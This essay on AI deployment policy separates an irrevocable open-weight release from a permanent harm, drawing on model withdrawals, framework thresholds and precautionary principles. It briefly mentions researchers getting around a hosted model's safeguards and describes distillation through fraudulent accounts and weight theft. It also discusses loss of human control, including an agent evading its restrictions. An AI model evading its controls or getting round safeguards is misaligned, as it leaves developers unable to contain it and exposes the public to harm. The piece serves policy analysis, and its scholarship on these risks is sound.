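# Irreversible release and irreversible harm in decisions to deploy AI models

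## What is the difference between an irreversible release and an irreversible harm?

AI developers make their models available in two main ways. In a hosted deployment, the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) on its own servers and offers the model as a service through an app or a programming interface. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. A developer can later shut down a hosted model but cannot recall a published one, and much of the worry about open release comes from this. Another worry is that people could use a capable model, in either form, to cause harms that cannot be repaired, such as deaths from an engineered pathogen. People usually call both the release and the harm "irreversible", which makes the two easy to confuse.

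Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released one model in both forms in the autumn of 2026, first on its own servers and then as open weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in late October as the company's most capable "3T-class" open-weight model, meaning one with roughly three trillion weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that people could use the model in Moonshot's apps and through its interface, but that the company had not yet released the weights, which it had promised by November 4. By November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), they were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Until then, Moonshot could have ended everyone's access by switching off its servers. After the release, other people could keep running the model on their own servers even if Moonshot did so.

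Publication also changed what Moonshot could do about safeguards, the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop harmful use. A host can check each request, ban accounts and tighten its rules at any time. A developer that publishes weights has to do its safeguard work before release. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* explains that outside developers can analyse an open-weight model and fine-tune it (train it further for their own task) without the original training data. They can also run it without filters. Moonshot seems to have planned for this. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. Maier found the company's account of how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs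 that take advantage of a software flaw) unusually frank for a launch post.

OpenAI had faced the same decision a year earlier. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model to allow more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes the reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated" (retired), in a post that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported the launch on August 5.

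### Ending access and repairing damage

Altman and Clark were talking about the act of publishing the weights, after which OpenAI would have no way to end access to them, whether or not anyone was ever harmed. Withdrawal means ending everyone's access to a deployed model, and an irrevocable release is one after which withdrawal is no longer possible. A permanent harm is damage that no feasible later action can repair. Whether a release is irrevocable depends on where the copies are and who controls them. Judging whether a harm is permanent requires looking at the people harmed, and the answer would be the same if no AI model had been involved.

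Permanence is also different from scale. A harm is catastrophic if it is very large, whether or not it is permanent. The reporting deadlines in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI models, hint at this difference. A developer that signs the code has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report that its model led to a death. Because a death is at least as irreversible, the shorter deadline must reflect something besides permanence, presumably how many people depend on the infrastructure.

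Writers on nuclear energy encountered the distinction between act and consequence before writers on AI did. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) used the histories of nuclear power in India, France and the United States to derive two conditions for calling a technology reversible. A society must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and must be able to undo its undesirable outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic. A country could meet the first condition but fail the second if it closed every reactor and still had waste that stays dangerous for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Bergen's *Reversible experiments*, which is both an article and a chapter of the 2017 work, applies both conditions to burying such waste deep underground and concludes that burial does not count as reversible.

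Bergen requires both conditions to hold, so the word "irreversible" alone doesn't tell readers which one has failed. This ambiguity may do little damage in nuclear policy, but in a decision about AI deployment it makes it harder to see what most needs examining, because the developer chooses the deployment mode directly and has at best an indirect influence on whether people can recover from a harm.

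The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* treats the irreversibility of harm separately from the way a model is released. It lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the characteristics a risk may have, meaning that the risk, once it materialises, brings changes that are permanent or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy. "Release and distribution strategies" appears in a different list, of factors that might give rise to a risk, along with access to tools and the model's vulnerability to theft. The definition of a "resolved" incident also separates harm from risk, since the developer must have taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related risk. After a death, a developer cannot rectify the harm, but if it hosts the model, it can still address the continuing risk by changing or withdrawing it. It has far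 fewer options if it has published the weights.

### Degrees of irreversibility

One objection to the concept of irreversibility is that everything is irreversible, because time runs one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) accepts this. Someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working cannot get that afternoon back, and a five-year delay to an oil project means five years without that oil. A hosted deployment is also irreversible in this trivial sense, because withdrawing the model does not change the fact that it was available.

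As Sunstein observes, whether an act is irreversible depends on how it is described, so a claim of irreversibility should specify the act. If openly releasing a model is described as "putting a file on Hugging Face", the developer can reverse it by deleting the file. But the same event can be described as "putting a capability into the public's hands", and deleting the file does not reverse that, because other people have copies by then. Altman had this broader description in mind when he said that weights cannot come back, and it is the one that matters for safety.

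Even under a fixed description, reversibility is usually a matter of degree. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system. It sets out a range that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Where a change falls on this range depends on how long its impacts last, what it costs to revoke, and how far something else can substitute for what was lost.

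Substitutability is the least obvious of these. According to Verbruggen, it depends on how much people value the strict identity of a thing compared with the job it does. If an attacker uses a model to help wreck an electricity company's computers, new machines can do the same work, and hardly anyone cares that they are different machines. The harm may be expensive, but it is near the reversible end of the range. If the same attack wipes the only copies of a family's photographs, a new hard drive doesn't replace the photographs. If somebody dies because the power fails, there is no substitute, because the survivors valued that particular person. One attack can therefore cause harms at several points of the range, so calling the whole attack reversible or irreversible is not very informative.

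Verbruggen also measures how revocable an action is. For a given degree of substitutability, this depends on the cost of revoking the action, which changes over time. Mielniczuk and Pi (2016), in *Reversal Costs*, name the cost of undoing a decision and argue that it figures in the background of all decision-making. Withdrawing a hosted model is costly because customers have built products on it and revenue stops. This cost grows the longer the service runs, so hosted deployment drifts from flexibility towards rigidity, but the developer can still withdraw the model if it has to. Withdrawing published weights costs very little until someone downloads the file. Open release then moves quickly to preclusion, because strangers hold copies that the developer cannot find.

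A claim of irreversibility also needs a timescale, which authors often leave out. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) read 996 scientific articles in full and found 91 that made substantive use of the terms. About three quarters of those 91 did not define them, but the reviewers could still make out two senses. Some scientists use "irreversible" categorically, for ends such as extinction. Others use it relative to a human concern, so that a change counts as irreversible if recovery would take much longer than the period people care about, even if it would eventually happen naturally. In this sense, an aquifer that will stay poisoned for eight hundred years is irreversibly poisoned for the town that drinks from it. The definition of permanent harm as damage beyond *feasible* repair is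 closer to the relative sense.

Whether a change can be reversed also depends on who has to reverse it, and on their money, skills and values. A bank that loses its records in an attack may restore them from backups within a week, while a small clinic with no backups may close. Similarly, anyone who has downloaded a model can undo the release for themselves by deleting their copy, but the developer cannot make them do so. A release is irrevocable when neither the developer nor anyone else can end access for everyone, and one person who refuses to delete their copy is enough to make it so.

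### Lost choices and unique losses

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, finds two separate reasons for concern about irreversibility, one from environmental economics and one from environmental ethics. The economists' reason is lost flexibility. If people do not know how bad something will turn out to be, and expect to know more later, it is worth giving something up to keep their choices open in the meantime. The value of keeping a choice open is called its option value. The ethicists' reason is that some things, such as a species, are unique, and money or other goods are no real equivalent for them. Sunstein adds that unique things are not infinitely valuable and that people trade them off all the time, but that losing one is a different kind of loss. In his view, climate change best fits the economists' conception, and the extinction of species best fits the ethicists'. He extends both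 conceptions to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics and avian flu.

An irrevocable release is close to a pure case of lost flexibility. On the day of publication, nobody has died and nothing unique has been destroyed, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model, add a safeguard for everyone, or shut out a class of users once it learns what they are doing. A death fits the other conception, irreparable loss, which *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes as a loss where nothing can restore the earlier state, or where whatever can be done is not enough. For example, a bereaved family can be compensated, but compensation does not make up for the death.

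Sunstein's distinction does not fit perfectly, because he is sorting losses rather than separating acts from their consequences, and a permanent harm can destroy choices as well as lives. Still, it helps avoid the common mistake of treating the irrevocability of a release as an injury in itself. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein remarks, but it does not call for special precautions. Irreversibility is a reason for caution only when the change is for the worse and large enough to matter. If a developer publishes the weights of a small model that can do little more than sort customers' emails, the release is irrevocable, but the developer has given up almost nothing because it would never have wanted to withdraw them.

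### Four combinations

If the two properties are distinct, they can combine in four ways. The table shows one repairable harm and one permanent harm, each under a reversible and an irreversible release.

| | Withdrawable release (hosted model) | Irrevocable release (published weights) |
|---|---|---|
| **Repairable harm** | A criminal uses a hosted model to break into a company and lock its files. The developer bans the account, and the company restores its files from backups. | A criminal does the same with a downloaded model. The company restores its files, but the criminal keeps the model and can attack again. |
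| **Permanent harm** | An attacker uses a hosted model to help make and spread a pathogen. The developer shuts the model down. The people who died are still dead. | An attacker does the same with a downloaded model. The people who died are still dead, and the model remains in circulation. |

A release can be irreversible without the harm being irreversible, and vice versa. A company attacked with the help of a downloaded model can sometimes restore its files, even though the developer can't recall the weights. If a hosted model contributes to people's deaths, that harm is permanent even if the developer still controls the weights and withdraws the model.

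The columns and the rows also attach to different things. A release is withdrawable or irrevocable as a whole, and it can change column in one direction only. Kimi K3.1 Pro moved from left to right when Moonshot published it, and a thief who copied a hosted model's weights could move that model the same way against its developer's will. The rows belong to particular events. One model might figure in a thousand break-ins that companies recover from and in one death, so it makes no sense to ask which row the model is in. (Which of the harms people fear from AI really belong in the lower row is a factual question, and a harder one than these examples suggest.)

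In the upper row, control over the weights is clearly useful. The company gets its files back either way, but only a developer that hosts its model can cut off the attacker's access before the next attempt. The lower row is more awkward for anyone who objects to open release because it cannot be undone. Suppose they fear a one-shot harm, which can happen only once because it ends or transforms everything that was at stake. After such a harm, a developer that hosted its model could still shut it down, but nothing would be left to protect, so a developer that had published its weights would be no worse off for being unable to do so. Objectors therefore need to explain why it matters that the release is irrevocable if the harm is permanent in both columns.

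## What makes a released model impossible to withdraw?

In June 2026 the US developer Anthropic withdrew two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order received on June 12 barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Access returned on July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

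The developer of a hosted model can end access to it, patch its safeguards, see what people do with it, and ban users. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks. Bans depend on this kind of monitoring, because a host has to notice misuse before it can ban anyone for it.

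### What copying takes away

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, and every request passes through them. People who download the weights run the model on their own or rented machines, so the developer never receives their requests and cannot read, filter or refuse them.

All four losses follow from this. The developer can't end access, because a copy works without the original. It can't see how the model is used, because no record of the requests comes back, and it can't ban anyone, because there are no accounts. It can publish a corrected version, but that is a new file and leaves existing copies unchanged. The correction therefore reaches only users who choose to download it, and the people its safeguards are meant to stop will keep the old version.

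The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes the same losses in *AI Model Weights*, and adds that people can keep sharing weights by other means after a site like Hugging Face removes them. The French developer Mistral published one of its models through BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down because users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, accepts that there are many degrees of access to models but makes one sharp distinction, at the point where the public can download the weights.

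A licence gives the developer grounds to sue a user it can identify, but it does not restore the powers the developer lost by releasing the model. The file runs just as well for people who ignore the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case of Meta, whose open models were allegedly put to Chinese military use although the licence explicitly prohibited it. Changing the licence later achieves even less, because the new terms generally apply to new downloads and the copies already in circulation keep working.

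### Two attempts to pull published weights

Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. The cloud company OctoAI had put it online at almost the same moment Microsoft withdrew it, and kept offering it under another name as an "experimental" model. On April 26, the GitHub user ethanc8 posted *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (2024), a list of places to find copies, and invited others to add to it.

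Microsoft reacted about as fast as anyone could expect. Anthropic also acted within hours, and it succeeded because nobody outside the company had to give anything back. Microsoft's deletion did have one small effect. The GitHub user had not checked that the listed copies matched the originals, so anyone who used one had to trust a stranger or compare the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with the original's.

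The second case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, reported in December 2023 that the training data for such generators included images of child sexual abuse. He later called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such material. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway describing the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining.

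Copies soon replaced the model that Runway removed from Hugging Face. One user's page there, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, is labeled an archival re-upload of it. Another copy on the site, which a community group maintains, showed 2.36 million downloads in November 2025, more than a year after the removal. This is a weak test of what a determined campaign to withdraw a model could achieve, because Runway presented its deletion as housekeeping and Hugging Face could have deleted the popular copy.

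### Partial limits on a published model

Fortune (2023) reported Thiel's proposal that legitimate platforms stop offering old versions of Stable Diffusion for download, which would leave them available only on obscure, illegitimate sites. This would not fully withdraw them, but it could still prevent a lot of harm. Many people who make abusive images are presumably not very determined, and some would give up if the model took an evening to find. The obstacle would do much less to prevent a harm that a single patient attacker could cause.

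Websites also apply their rules unevenly. Hugging Face took down several models that made Xi Jinping sing but left up models that did the same for Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Models deleted from one site can reappear on another. After the model-sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, 404 Media found Civitai models of real people on Hugging Face, along with software for transferring them in batches. Deleting a model's original files also leaves altered versions in place. By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026).

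Hardware is a stronger limit, at least for the largest models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that open weights are available to anyone who has "the needed computing power", but some models need a lot of it. A model with three trillion weights fills three terabytes at one byte per weight, and a computer has to keep most of this in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes, so a user would need about 94 cards, or 47 after compressing each weight to half a byte, and few people have that many at home. Most users of such a model will rent machines from a cloud company or pay one to run it for them, and the company can refuse.

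For this reason NTIA expects legal takedown requests to work better against large and heavily used models, which tend to run in commercial data centres. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours turning to the firms that provide access to models, which are often in the best position to act. But cloud companies may not want to refuse to serve a withdrawn model. OctoAI, for example, chose to serve WizardLM-2 after Microsoft had withdrawn it. Hardware requirements also don't stop people from keeping a copy. Someone who can't afford to run the model today can store its three terabytes on an ordinary hard drive until computing gets cheaper.

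Governments can also use export controls, but these place a duty on whoever sends something abroad, so they work only if the government can find and punish the sender. The order of June 12 met this condition because the sender was Anthropic. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. A similar order would have been useless against GLM-5.2, because Z.ai is outside US jurisdiction and the people with copies needed nothing more from Z.ai.

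*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that developers lose control once they publish a model, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. These include hosted services and the chips that run large models. A government could also intervene before a developer publishes. However, an article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy what makes the models open. Controls of this kind prevent an open release rather than make it revocable.

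### Dependence on a model

Even if a government could find every copy of a published model, the people running those copies might be unable to stop using them quickly. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the foreword, the two chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

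How long it would take to remove the AI models is less clear. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the warning as several years and billions of dollars. In the foreword, the chairmen use those figures to describe the pattern that Huawei and ZTE followed, which they believe is starting again. About AI models they write only that replacing derivatives "can take months of work". Both estimates could be right, since one company might switch models in months, while finding every product that contains them across a whole economy could take years. The chairmen were arguing for action against Chinese models, and the comparison with Huawei suits their case, but it is loose because replacing a model doesn't require removing equipment from towers. Their point about tracing is stronger, because companies can rename a model, adapt it and build it into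 other products without disclosing where it came from, whereas a radio stays where it was installed.

Customers come to depend on hosted models too. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a deployed commercial model as a service on which hundreds of millions of users depend, and think the June order taught foreign governments and businesses not to rely on American AI. That dependence did not stop Anthropic from cutting off its customers' access on June 12. When weights are published, only the users can stop the model from running, and those who depend on it have a reason to keep using it.

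A developer may also regain some influence if customers depend on its other products. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) sees China's free models as part of a commercial strategy to give away the weights and sell the other technology customers need to use them. The developer could then put pressure on customers by cutting off support or new versions, but it still couldn't switch off the version they already have.

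### How a hosted model can get out

A developer can withdraw a hosted model only while no one else has a copy of its weights. In early 2023 Meta offered a language model to researchers who applied for it, and within weeks someone had leaked the weights online. A thief who breaks into a developer's servers can also leak a model's weights. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood alleged that Chinese companies' successes are increasingly part of a state-backed campaign to extract and steal American AI technology.

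The theft of a model's weights makes its release strictly irrevocable, because the developer can shut down its own service but not the thief's copy. An intelligence agency would probably keep the weights to itself, leaving one dangerous user instead of millions. If the thief posted them on BitTorrent, the result would be the same as an open release, except that the developer would have had no chance to prepare the model for one, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data.

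Distillation can reproduce a model's behavior without stealing anything. The distiller sends a hosted model many requests and trains a second model to produce similar answers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had done this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. A host can ban the accounts once it notices them, but it cannot retrieve the answers already collected. The second model works without the first. It may also lack the original's safeguards, as the committee chairmen warned when they opened their investigation, according to MeriTalk.

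The second model is an imitation, though, and can learn only what the answers reveal. If a host refuses to answer questions about pathogens, a distiller has no such answers to train on, whereas a thief gets whatever the model knows. Distillation therefore copies only some of a model's abilities. If the distiller then publishes the new model's weights, the copied abilities can't be withdrawn, even though the original developer never released anything.

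Users can also save what a hosted model tells them. An article in Just Security treats model outputs as a separate security problem that persists whatever restrictions a government places on weights. By the time Anthropic disabled Fable 5, the Amazon researchers already had a list of vulnerabilities and code showing how to exploit one of them, and the shutdown did not delete that code from their computers. This hardly mattered, because every other model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. A saved answer is also less useful than a saved model, since its owner can't ask a follow-up question when something goes wrong, though for some harms one good answer might be enough.

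The June withdrawal is good evidence that a host can end access to a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic ended access on the day of the order, although it disagreed with the reasons, and restored it nineteen days later. But the episode did not test whether withdrawal limits the damage from an attack, because Anthropic knew of no case in which bypassing the safeguards had led to damage. If there had been such an attack, the shutdown could have stopped the attacker from using the model again, but it could not have undone the damage.

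## Which of the feared harms are permanent, and which can recur?

Cutting off an attacker's access to a model is useful only if the attacker could otherwise do more damage. Whether they could depends on the kind of harm, and words like "catastrophic" and "irreversible" don't distinguish between four relevant properties. Scale is how many people a harm hurts, and how badly. Permanence is whether any feasible action can repair it. Speed is how quickly the damage happens once triggered, which determines how long anyone has to step in. Recurrence is whether the harm is one-shot or can be repeated for as long as the means to cause it exist.

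In the EU's code of practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists irreversibility, "high velocity" and "asymmetric impact" as separate characteristics of risk. High velocity means that a risk may outpace attempts to mitigate it, and asymmetric impact means that a few people can cause disproportionate damage. The list does not include recurrence, which matters because withdrawing a model can only prevent harms that have not happened yet.

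People easily mistake permanence for an inability to recur. A murder is permanent, but a murderer who escapes can kill again.

### Deaths and recovery

A harm can also be permanent for individuals but not for the population. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and the population took roughly two hundred years to return to its earlier level.

Philosophers who study the worst catastrophes classify them by whether recovery is possible. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Besides extinction, he includes a civilisation that stagnates permanently, one that reaches technological maturity in a form flawed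 beyond repair, and one that reaches maturity in good condition but later ruins its prospects permanently. Any of these outcomes would be an existential catastrophe.

By this definition, a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if it came to power without killing anyone. The definition covers only what remains possible afterwards, so an event can fall outside it and still cause immense suffering. It is also hard to apply, because people living through a collapse could only predict whether their descendants would recover.

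An existential catastrophe can essentially happen only once, because it permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. After a lesser catastrophe, society can recover, but it can also be attacked again. The argument that a developer gains nothing from being able to withdraw a model after a permanent harm is therefore strongest for existential catastrophes and much weaker for a pandemic that kills a million people.

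### Four feared harms

The table classifies four harms that people fear from capable AI models.

| | Scale | Permanence | Speed | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineered pandemic** | Up to millions of deaths, conceivably many more | Deaths are permanent; societies usually recover | Weeks to months | Repeatable, unless it ends civilisation |
| **Attack on infrastructure** | From one town to a whole country | Operators can usually restore service; deaths and some lost data are permanent | Immediate | Repeatable |
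| **Loss of human control over AI** | From one system to all of humanity | Permanent only if people cannot regain control | Unknown, possibly slow | Small losses are repeatable; a complete and lasting one is one-shot |
| **Leaked knowledge** | Depends on what people do with it | The secrecy is gone for good, but the knowledge may lose its use | Fast to spread, often slow to use | A secret gets out once, but people can use it many times |

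OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, warns that enabling many people to create a new pathogen as severe as the worst known ones "could cause millions of deaths". A pandemic is slower than a blackout, though, because the disease has to pass from person to person. Well over a million people had died by the time the first Covid-19 vaccines arrived, about a year after the disease appeared, but the vaccines still saved many others. One pandemic also doesn't prevent another, and a group that wants to kill many people may try more than once. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 without causing any known infections, then killed people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and again in 1995. An engineered pandemic would be a one-shot harm only if it ended civilisation or the human species, and that is a much stronger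 assumption than that it would be terrible.

Attacks on infrastructure are the clearest case of a repeatable harm. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. A year later, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. But replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, and any deaths during a blackout are permanent.

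The EU code has a special category for the worst of these events, "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Read strictly, the category would cover almost nothing, since operators nearly always restore service eventually. Neither Ukrainian blackout would count. The category makes more sense if "irreversible" means that recovery takes longer than the people affected can wait, a relative sense that Buhr and colleagues found in environmental science. A month without power might then qualify even if the grid was eventually restored. The code's glossary doesn't define the word, yet a developer that judges the disruption from a serious cyberattack to be reversible has five days to report the attack instead of two.

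Whether loss of human control over AI is permanent or can recur depends on the definition. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* limits the term to cases where people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and "cannot feasibly regain" that power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when a model evades the controls of its developer or user. It doesn't require the loss to last. If an AI agent evaded its restrictions for an hour before staff shut it down, that could be a loss of control in OpenAI's sense, and it could recur. In Meta's sense, it would be at most a near miss, though such incidents may be evidence about permanent loss of control.

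Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow a loss of control, because a system beyond human control would not always perform as intended, but it doesn't try to predict how soon. People might therefore lose control for good long before anyone died. Meta also thinks loss of control may be about as likely with any type of deployment, including internal use, whereas it expects biological and cyber catastrophes to come mainly from people misusing deployed models. It offers no estimates for this. But if Meta is right, loss of control, which best fits the one-shot description, also depends least on whether a developer hosts a model or publishes it.

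A secret that has spread can't become secret again, but leaked knowledge does harm only when someone uses it, so the danger may still pass. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool that it had obtained from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw in March, but many computers did not have it. Attackers were therefore able to use the tool in the WannaCry attack in May, which disrupted British hospitals, and in the NotPetya attack in June. Once a computer had the fix, it was safe from the tool, even though the tool was still public. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen is harder to neutralise, because people can't patch their bodies like software and a vaccine may not exist.

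### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that once the outcome occurs, the severe harms are felt immediately or are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

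In the framework, "irremediable" describes the harm, not whether the developer can withdraw the model. An attack can meet this criterion whether the attacker used a hosted model or downloaded weights. The framework covers the release of weights separately. Releasing an existing model's weights can trigger a new assessment, and testers may need to fine-tune a model before release, as an attacker could afterwards.

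The criterion doesn't select for permanence either, because a harm can meet it by being instantaneous or irremediable. A huge blackout that engineers fix within days qualifies because it is instantaneous. The criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and fixable. The remaining harms leave little chance to intervene before the damage is done. This matters to a host because one of the safeguards OpenAI describes, monitoring that catches malicious users before they have done "an unacceptable scale of harm", needs time to work.

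OpenAI measures severity by scale alone. Its threshold for severe harm is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold therefore covers both permanent losses, such as deaths, and losses a country can recover from, such as $300 billion in damage. OpenAI did consider whether harms could be remedied when it chose its categories. It began to track AI self-improvement separately, partly because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could be impossible to remedy.

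OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria. Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* had used almost the same words that February (Meta, 2025). It also mixes two of the properties by defining a catastrophic outcome as one with large-scale, devastating "and potentially irreversible" effects. In June, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, similarly wrote of impacts that could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

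Both companies have since revised their policies or begun to. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the second version of its framework on April 8. The new version keeps the criterion word for word and adds loss of control to the earlier categories of cyber, chemical and biological risk. It also excludes some catastrophic harms, for example because they "unfold gradually" or people can partly remedy them. This is looser than the criterion, under which a gradual harm should still count if nobody can remedy it. That is, or should be, why the framework includes loss of control, whose timing Meta says it can't foresee.

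In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework.

The legal framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 sets a much lower bar. Its definition of systemic risk includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". Counting by incident can miss harms that recur, though it works for those that happen only once. If attackers used a model in twenty attacks that each killed five people, a hundred people would die, but no single attack would reach fifty deaths. The definition could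 still cover such a series, since it only "includes" the fifty-death case, but the threshold is no reason to add the attacks together. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Two precautionary principles

For decades, environmental law has not clearly distinguished the scale of a harm from its permanence. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, calls for precautions against "serious or irreversible damage". Sunstein quotes the declaration in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and proposes separate principles for catastrophic harm and irreversible harm.

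Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay something now for an "option" to prevent it later. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is to take special precautions against worst-case scenarios. Sunstein gives three grounds for this second principle. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, meaning their size multiplied by their probability. Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and brings benefits only in the distant future. Sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the worst case.

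The irreversibility and catastrophe principles support different measures when a harm is permanent or catastrophic but not both. Suppose a hosted model might reveal the medical histories of a few hundred patients. The loss of privacy would be permanent but not catastrophic, so only the irreversibility principle applies, and it supports paying for a way to shut the service down. An attack that stopped a country's payment system for a week could be catastrophic even if banks later restored every record. The catastrophe principle would then support spending on backups and drills now, while the irreversibility principle would give little further reason to do so.

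The irreversibility and catastrophe principles can also diverge over a harm that is both permanent and catastrophic, such as an engineered pandemic. A developer that hosts its model has an option in Sunstein's sense, because it can withdraw the model if the danger turns out to be greater than it thought. But the option is of no use against an attack that comes without warning. If a user could get what they need from the model in an afternoon, the developer would have followed the irreversibility principle and done little about the worst case. The catastrophe principle would give the developer reason to remove dangerous knowledge before deployment or check who gets access, and would give governments reason to stockpile vaccines. With months of warning, the ability to withdraw the model would itself be a good precaution against the worst case, so the two principles would diverge much less.

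The irreversibility principle is much weaker once regulators know how bad and how likely a harm is, because they no longer need to keep a choice open while they find out. The catastrophe principle still applies, because a one-in-a-thousand chance that a million people will die amounts to a thousand expected deaths even when the risk is well understood.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

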